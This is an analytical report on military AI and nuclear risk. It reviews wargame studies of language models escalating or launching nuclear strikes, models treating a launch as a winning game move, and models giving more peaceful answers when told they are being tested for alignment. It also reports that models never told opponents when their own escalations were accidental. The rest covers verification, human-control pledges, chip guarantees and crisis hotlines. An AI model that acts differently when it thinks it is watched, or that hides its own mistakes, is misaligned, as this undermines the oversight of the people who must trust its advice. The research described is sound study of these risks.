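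Alarming language does not seem to explain the difference either. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2's combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use rose only from 13 to 17 percent. The most likely causes seem to be that the benchmark had no deadlines, no score and no opponent who exploited restraint.

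In both studies, models threatened destruction far more readily than they carried it out. The results match less closely on the difference between tactical and strategic weapons. Payne's models used tactical weapons freely but nearly always stopped short of all-out war. In the benchmark, only DeepSeek and ERNIE gave significantly different answers when the added sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead of a strategic one. However, that comparison counts threats and use together, so it could easily miss the kind of restraint Payne observed.

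### Games and tests

Models may use nuclear weapons in these studies because they recognise a game and try to win it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. When asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer. When the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game, all nine models played. They advised a nuclear-armed country whose leaders expected to win against an opponent with no nuclear weapons and no means of retaliating. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93 to 100 percent of runs, even when its side was already winning. Its answer in one run included the explanation that the game had no penalty for launching. This was correct under the rules, so the recommendation is poor evidence of what the model would advise about a real city.

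Touchent also found that the language used could change the result, even though it had no strategic meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, advising a side that was already winning, launched in 40 percent of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Telling it to reason in English raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent, while telling it to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, gave 37 percent. Because the launch rate varies this much with language, it does not measure a settled attitude to nuclear weapons.

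Models can also appear more peaceful in tests than they would be in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were, on a scale from 0 to 100, to start a "full-scale war", which sounds like a conventional one. The average score was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began by saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. Every model's score fell, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is also in the benchmark, dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. A multiple-choice question about nuclear war may look like a safety test even without such a statement, so the low rates of nuclear use in the benchmark could be partly a response to being tested.

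Payne answers the related criticism that the Cold War setting led the models to act out a familiar script. The three models behaved very differently in the same setting, and each behaved consistently whichever side it played. This shows that the setting did not determine their behaviour, but all of them could still have been playing to win.

The list of options also affects the models' answers. The benchmark offers one form of restraint and four forms of threat or force, but no conditional offers or requests for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 arms control answers. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation. The finding that some models reject arms control about 70 percent of the time may therefore partly reflect the lack of a middle option. Jensen and colleagues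 reply that most of the alternatives the models proposed resembled a listed option. At least one of two reviewers matched 28 of the 40 alternatives across all subjects to the model's usual answer.

### The missing human comparison

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people face the same decisions as the models. In the wargame on hacked nuclear command, 9 percent of human teams used nuclear weapons in the more severe scenario, but those teams planned one response to a scripted enemy and had no territory score to protect. Comparing that figure with Payne's 95 percent would therefore provide little evidence about how people and machines differ. Jensen and colleagues explain that a fair comparison would need answers from a wide range of experts, because experts disagree sharply about nuclear policy, and they recommend collecting those answers next.

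*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) is one of the few studies to compare models directly with people, though the people were students and the exercises mostly did not involve nuclear questions. Six models received the same briefings and options as business students in four crisis exercises, including a dispute over Greenland. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so guessing would produce agreement of roughly 17 to 33 percent. In the second round, then, the models matched the students' choices little more often than chance, though another group of students might not have done much better.

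Solopova and colleagues also found that the models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning. Payne's models, by contrast, wrote at length about bluffing and exploiting weakness. Payne had instructed them to judge their opponent's credibility on every turn, so the difference may come from the instructions as much as from the models.

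### Advice and autonomous play

Payne's figures on nuclear use and concessions, and Rivera's on escalation, come from simulations in which models act as national leaders and nobody can overrule them. The figures would apply directly if a state let a model run a crisis, but no state is known to do so. They are weak evidence of how a model would behave when drafting options for a general, who can reject them.

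The benchmark's results on consistency matter more directly for using models as advisers. For 24 percent of escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some of its five answers and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five and five officers each ask it the same question, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of them receives that recommendation. An officer who wants it can also keep asking until it appears. Staff could guard against this by asking many times and reporting how often each recommendation appeared.

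Jensen and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of 1, and Elbaum and Panter's experiment suggests that a lower setting would make the answers more uniform. But uniform answers are not necessarily sound. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

Two of Payne's findings also apply to advice, because intelligence staff might ask a model to predict a rival's behaviour or explain an incident. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponent's next action by at least 200 points on the ladder in 11 percent of its forecasts. Claude made the same kind of error when it was far ahead, one turn before a deadline. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, and GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

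Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Models usually treated an opponent's accident as deliberate, which was a reasonable guess because at least 85 percent of nuclear-level actions were intended. Their handling of their own accidents is more worrying, because the prompts invited them to consider telling the opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and none ever did. Silence may have helped them in a contest for territory, but a leader whose forces have fired a missile by mistake needs an adviser who recommends calling the other side at once.

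None of these studies tested how people make decisions after receiving a model's advice. Automation bias could lead some officers to follow bad advice, while others might ignore a model that recommended a nuclear threat. Researchers could settle much of this uncertainty by giving several groups of officers the same simulated crisis and showing only some groups a model's recommendation.

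## Agreements, safeguards and their verification

Most nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but outsiders cannot check whether any of them keeps the promise. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, by contrast, limited objects that the other side could count, so each government had a good chance of noticing if the other cheated on a large scale. Exploits and AI models are much harder to count. Agreements about them work best where a state would gain little by cheating, and several useful safeguards need no agreement.

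### How inspectors counted warheads

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites could photograph the silos, bases and large vehicles that these weapons need. Twice a year, each government gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers and their locations. Inspectors then visited bases at short notice, chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts had covered to hide the design.

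The inspectors needed to check only a sample of Russia's missiles, and they could count the warheads on up to ten missiles a year. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random inspections would have had a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of exposing it. If Russia had cheated on one missile in a hundred, the chance would have been only about 10 percent, but such a small violation would hardly have changed the military balance.

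Inspectors sometimes needed instruments to tell banned weapons from permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that distinguished the missiles by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Trained people on both sides could check such a measurement against an agreed standard.

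### What ended with New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals, those of Russia and the United States, without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) adds that Russia also halted the data exchanges, although both sides said they still respected the limits. The expiry therefore ended the limits, the legal basis for resuming inspections, and the ban on interfering with the satellites the other side used to check compliance.

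If there are no inspections, a state can add warheads to existing missiles without satellites detecting the change. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Assessing Strategic Risks after the Expiration of New START*, notes that American Minuteman III missiles carry one warhead each but were built for up to three. The United States has about 400 of them, so it could in principle add about 800 warheads without building new silos. Russia's planned Sarmat missile could carry 10 to 15. Rakotoarimanga expects military planners on both sides to assume the worst.

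The treaty has not been replaced. Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year if the United States did the same. The day after it expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw a need for quick talks. Their militaries had just agreed to restore a high-level dialogue that had lapsed in 2021. Six months later, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), the United States still wanted a better agreement that included China, and Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

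On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but sets no limits and does not mention AI or cyber operations. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that there was no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. Under a 1988 agreement that remains in place, Washington and Moscow notify each other before they launch long-range ballistic missiles. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to do so.

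### Exploits and AI models under the same test

| | Missiles and bombers | Exploits | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can satellites see them? | Yes, except submarines at sea | No | Only the large data centres |
| Can inspectors examine one without ruining it? | Yes, with the warheads covered | No; the target could fix the flaw | Partly; they may learn secrets and still not know how it will behave |
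| Can a state prove it has given one up? | Yes, by cutting up the launcher | No; it may have a copy | No; it may have a copy |
| How much does one hidden item matter? | Little | It could decide a crisis | The owner can run thousands of copies |
| Civilian use | Almost none | Security firms search for the same flaws | Throughout the economy |

Exploits fail almost every part of the test. AI models do slightly better because training a leading one takes a large data centre, but a finished model fits on a portable hard drive. Fujimoto and Benz write that no method can reliably detect harmful behaviour by an AI system before it happens. Researchers can partly trace how a model produces its answers internally, but not all experts would yet accept the results as proof.

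AI also advances faster than diplomats negotiate. New START took about a year to negotiate. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated, it grows nearly sixfold in a year. A limit based on what models could do when talks began might be out of date before anyone signed it.

How much checking an agreement needs depends on what a state could gain by breaking it. Let G be the gain from cheating unnoticed, L the loss if the rival finds out, and d the chance that it does. Cheating pays if

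(1 − d)G > dL.

A state that cheats gains G if it goes undetected and loses L if it is caught, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the probability of detection exceeds G/(G + L). If L is 30 and G is 10, that threshold is 25 percent, which New START's inspectors could reach for large violations. If L stays at 30 but G is 60, as it might be for secret access that could decide a war, the threshold rises to 67 percent, and no known method is that likely to find a well-hidden exploit. If G is close to zero, a promise can hold without inspections.

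### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point. According to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), this was the first time China had taken this position, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the agreement an important first step.

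The agreement covers only the last step before a launch order. AI software could filter the satellite data, put the chance of an attack at 97 percent, choose the targets and draft three options for the president. If the president then picked one, the government would have kept its promise, because a person made the decision. Several other commitments go further.

| Commitment | What people must control | Position of nuclear-armed states |
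|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 2022 | All actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use | France, the United Kingdom and the United States made it |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China agreed |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command systems, including any AI in them | Six of nine voted against |
| Indian statement, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | India made it |
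| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | "Major military actions" | The United States and China agreed |

None of these commitments provides for verification, and it is hard to see how one could. Foreign observers at a command post could watch an officer read a screen and follow a procedure, but they could not tell how much the software had shaped what the screen showed. A government could give them a digital fingerprint of its warning software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. This would show that the software was the same as last year without revealing its contents, but it would not show what the software does or whether another computer was running a different version.

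Verification matters less for the launch decision itself, because a state gains little by secretly automating it. Automatic retaliation deters rivals only if they know about it, and a secret system mainly exposes its owner to accidents. States would be more tempted to cheat on limits for warning and targeting, where faster software could bring a military advantage. The Biden–Xi promise is easy to keep partly because it does not cover these uses.

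In a resolution adopted in December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for nuclear weapons. The UN press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the resolution, while China, India and Pakistan did not.

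Three of the opponents had promised something similar in 2022, so they were probably not objecting to human control itself. They may have disliked a demand from the Assembly, whose resolutions do not bind states, or a text broad enough to cover their whole command network. At a UN disarmament debate in October 2026, the United States also said that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. A broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among the five opponents, while France and the United Kingdom did not vote against it.

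India told the Assembly in October 2026 that people should decide on nuclear use, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. In early December, 75 states at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that five of the nine, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, have nonetheless helped fund a new UN research centre on AI and security. Robin Geiss, who heads the centre's parent institute, said it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control", because AI is entering so many supporting tasks.

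The US defence authorisation act for 2025 includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement that people act to carry out a presidential order. The statement sets no penalty and does not restrict most uses of AI in warning and advice. A 2023 bill would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) mentions two more bills, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026 to protect human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither had passed by late November.

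The newest promise is the broadest and the least clear. After the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". He did not define "major". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi said that the two countries should keep AI under human control, a more general statement that doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

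### A pledge not to attack nuclear command

Governments could also promise to keep out of each other's NC3. In the EastWest Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Attacks and Nuclear Weapons*, Pavel Sharikov of the Russian Academy of Sciences proposes that American and Russian leaders jointly declare that they do not intend to attack these systems with cyber operations or AI. His model is the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, under which both sides accepted that they were vulnerable. He concedes that the two countries would find it nearly impossible to agree on how to verify limits on AI.

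Both sides would benefit from keeping the pledge. Each would have less reason to predelegate launch authority or to fire on warning, and neither would enter a crisis overconfident because of a hidden advantage. China and Russia have already objected to this kind of threat. ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025) reports their complaint that the planned American "Golden Dome" missile defence would support ways of striking missiles and their supporting facilities before launch.

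However, states are strongly tempted to cheat. In an example with invented values, both states score 0 if neither has access to the other's nuclear command. If only one has access, it gains 10 and the other loses 20. If both have access, each loses 15. Each state does better with access whatever its rival does, so both end up with −15 although both would prefer 0. Repeated dealings can sometimes prevent this result because a state can punish cheating later, but only if it notices the cheating.

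Spying makes the pledge harder to write. If it banned only sabotage, a government that found foreign code in its warning network would not know whether the code was meant for spying or sabotage. A ban on all entry would be clearer, because any intrusion would break it. But it would deprive each side of intelligence that might show that a rival's alert was defensive, and it would make any intrusions that still occurred more frightening.

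In the earlier example of a shared data centre, suppose a total ban cut the chance of break-ins by attackers with no nuclear plans from 30 to 2 percent. An owner who detected every intruder would then find one about 3 percent of the time, down from 31 percent. But when the owner did find one, the chance of a nuclear strike would be 31 percent, up from 3 percent.

The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as nuclear command. A precise list of computers would help an attacker choose targets. A list of functions, such as missile warning and launch communications, would reveal less, but a state could then claim protection for a conventional air defence centre by giving it a small nuclear role.

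An American–Soviet agreement of 1971 avoids some of these problems. It requires each side to notify the other at once if it detects signs of interference with its missile warning systems or related communications that could create a risk of nuclear war. The victim sends the notification, so nobody has to verify the attacker's conduct. A victim may hesitate to send it, because doing so reveals that the intrusion has been discovered. In a crisis, though, the chance to hear an explanation before putting forces on alert outweighs this drawback.

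Even without verification, a pledge could do some good by restraining the government that made it. Military lawyers could block an operation that broke it, and commanders might need the president's approval to enter a network that carries nuclear warnings. These checks might stop an ambitious cyber unit from entering a shared data centre without understanding the risk, though they would not stop a leader who had decided to cheat.

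### What a state can do alone

Other measures protect a state whether or not its rivals cooperate.

| Measure | Danger it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews | Hidden faults, including one shared by many weapons | Produces a secret list of weaknesses that spies would want |
| Separate nuclear and conventional networks | Conventional attacks that accidentally damage nuclear command | Expensive duplicate sensors; each intrusion becomes more alarming |
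| More communication paths | An attacker blocking the order to retaliate | More equipment to protect, and more places to insert a false order |
| More time to decide | False alarms, corrupted data and forged video | Some land-based missiles may be lost in a real attack |
| Limits on automation | Accidental launch and cyber agents that exceed their orders | Slower operations; retaliation depends on somebody surviving to order it |

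Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear systems could fail or be misused. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. Isabelle Williams argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) that AI weakens the assumptions behind earlier reviews. Reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that tests can establish how they behave, or that human judgment is central to decisions. She wants reviews to cover intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations as well as command. This broader scope is sensible because a false assessment can mislead a president even when the launch system works.

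She also points out that developers of leading AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand AI. A review would need both kinds of expert, and the AI specialists would need security clearances. CNAS likewise recommends including AI in reviews of the US arsenal and setting technical criteria for when a person must be involved.

Extra communication paths can protect a real order, but they can also make a false one more likely. In the earlier example, an attacker had a 90 percent chance of blocking each of five independent channels. Suppose the attacker also has a 1 percent chance of sending a convincing false order through each channel, which would require defeating the launch codes. The results then depend on what the crews require before acting on an order.

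| Rule | Chance that a genuine order gets through | Chance that a false order gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10% | 1% |
| Five channels, any one is enough | 41% | 4.9% |
| Five channels, at least two must agree | 8% | 0.1% |

Requiring two channels to agree nearly eliminates false orders but also removes most of the protection for genuine ones. Better codes would reduce the risk of false orders without this drawback, so a government that adds channels should probably spend on codes too.

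Of these measures, giving leaders more time to decide counters the widest range of dangers. If a government stops planning to launch on warning, its leaders can wait to see whether a reported attack is real, rather than having to act quickly on data from a faulty satellite or a persuasive AI summary. The risk is lower for the United States, which keeps more than half of its deployed warheads on submarines, than for Russia, which would have to rely on its mobile launchers surviving an attack.

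Limits on automation should apply to hacking as well as to nuclear launches. A government could require a person's approval before an AI agent enters any new network, and forbid agents to use passwords they find. These rules would slow legitimate spying but make an agent less likely to stray into a nuclear warning system.

### Checking AI chips

Chips are the part of AI that is easiest to monitor under an agreement, much like missile launchers in nuclear arms control, because a leading model needs thousands of chips and few factories can make them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposal to add a small "guarantee processor" to each powerful AI chip, inside a case that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor would produce evidence of what the chip had done, such as whether it had taken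 part in a training run above an agreed size, and could also block forbidden tasks.

Rival states would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and expect governments to fear similar tampering with the device. One solution would be for two rival blocs to each make their own guarantee processor, with the device shutting down if the two processors gave different results. This might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. Inspectors from both blocs would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices.

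If inspectors test one device in 1,000 and a cheat has altered n devices, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^n. That is 63 percent for 1,000 altered devices and 0.1 percent for one. Sampling could therefore expose a secret attempt to train a large model, which needs many chips, just as it could expose extra warheads on many missiles. It would rarely expose the theft of a finished model, because one compromised device may be enough for that, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge.

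| Tool | What it can establish | Technical readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of data centres | That a large facility exists | In use |
| Digital fingerprints of software | That a program has not changed | Mature; not part of any nuclear agreement |
| Guarantee processors | How someone has used a chip | Parts exist; no device that rival states trust |
| Study of a model's internal workings | Why a model behaves as it does | Research; not accepted as proof |

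Aarne and Petrie think governments could introduce a basic version fairly quickly by adapting security chips already on sale. They are less confident about existing tamper-proof cases, because nobody can prove a physical barrier secure the way mathematicians can prove a program correct. An agreement would also have to account for the powerful chips already in use.

Even perfect chip checks would do little about the most immediate threat to nuclear command, the use of existing AI models to find software flaws, because this takes far fewer chips than training a new model. The UK institute's simulated network attacks cost between about $1 and $85 each. Chip checks are better suited to slowing or revealing the large projects that might produce a sudden advantage, such as software that can find nearly all of a rival's mobile missiles. They could also reduce the temptation to sabotage such a project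 on weak evidence.

### Communication in a crisis

The technology for crisis communication is mature. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. In 2013, they agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for messages about cyber incidents as well, and the Obama administration used that link in 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election.

The United States and China are further behind. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese account gave few details. Such a channel only helps if both sides answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

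Rakotoarimanga objects that hotlines and notifications depend on governments having hours or days to explain themselves, whereas leaders facing a missile warning may have minutes. This is a good reason not to rely on a phone call after the warning. But operators may find an intruder days or weeks before anyone fears a launch, and a message then could keep the intrusion from affecting how leaders interpret a later warning.

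The receiving government also has to believe the message. If a state's AI agent strays into a rival's warning network, saying it was an accident may not be enough, because an attacker would say the same. The state would be more convincing if it also described how the agent got in and which computers it reached. The rival could then check the account and close the flaw, and an attacker about to use that access would be reluctant to lose it.

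### The case against restraint

Opponents of limits argue that they put the states that obey them at a disadvantage. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", because it left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's tactical weapons. Trump called New START a bad deal that was being "grossly violated", and Russia had indeed stopped inspections and data exchanges. On AI, he told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year and he did not want to share its knowledge.

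The objection is strongest against a pledge to give up access to a rival's nuclear command. A state that honored the pledge could lose a way to limit the damage of a nuclear war, while a state that cheated would keep that advantage and might never be caught. North Korea complicates such a pledge because American planners may want the ability to stop its missiles before launch. Washington would give up less under a pledge that covered only Russia and China, since attackers have to design most cyber operations of this kind for a particular target.

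The objection that a rival could cheat in secret is much weaker against a promise to keep people in charge of launch decisions. A rival that secretly broke this promise would make its own forces more prone to accidents without making American submarines easier to find. That would endanger everyone, but if the United States did the same, it would only add a second source of accidents.

Giving up launch on warning is a harder case. Defenders of the policy argue that an attacker has less reason to strike silos it expects to be empty when its warheads arrive, and that a public promise to wait out an attack would remove that expectation. A state with secure submarines would lose little deterrence by making the promise, because the attacker would still face retaliation. A state without them might reasonably refuse until it had made its forces harder to destroy.

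The objection to New START also leaves out what the United States received in return for its restraint. Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, told Fox News that "we did lose something" when the treaty ended. Until they stopped, inspections gave American planners information about Russian warheads that satellites could not supply. A new treaty that included China would be better, but China refuses three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each, and it would still be well behind with the 1,000 it is expected to have by 2030. China could agree to exchange launch notices or warnings about interference, however, because this would not require equal numbers or limit its arsenal.
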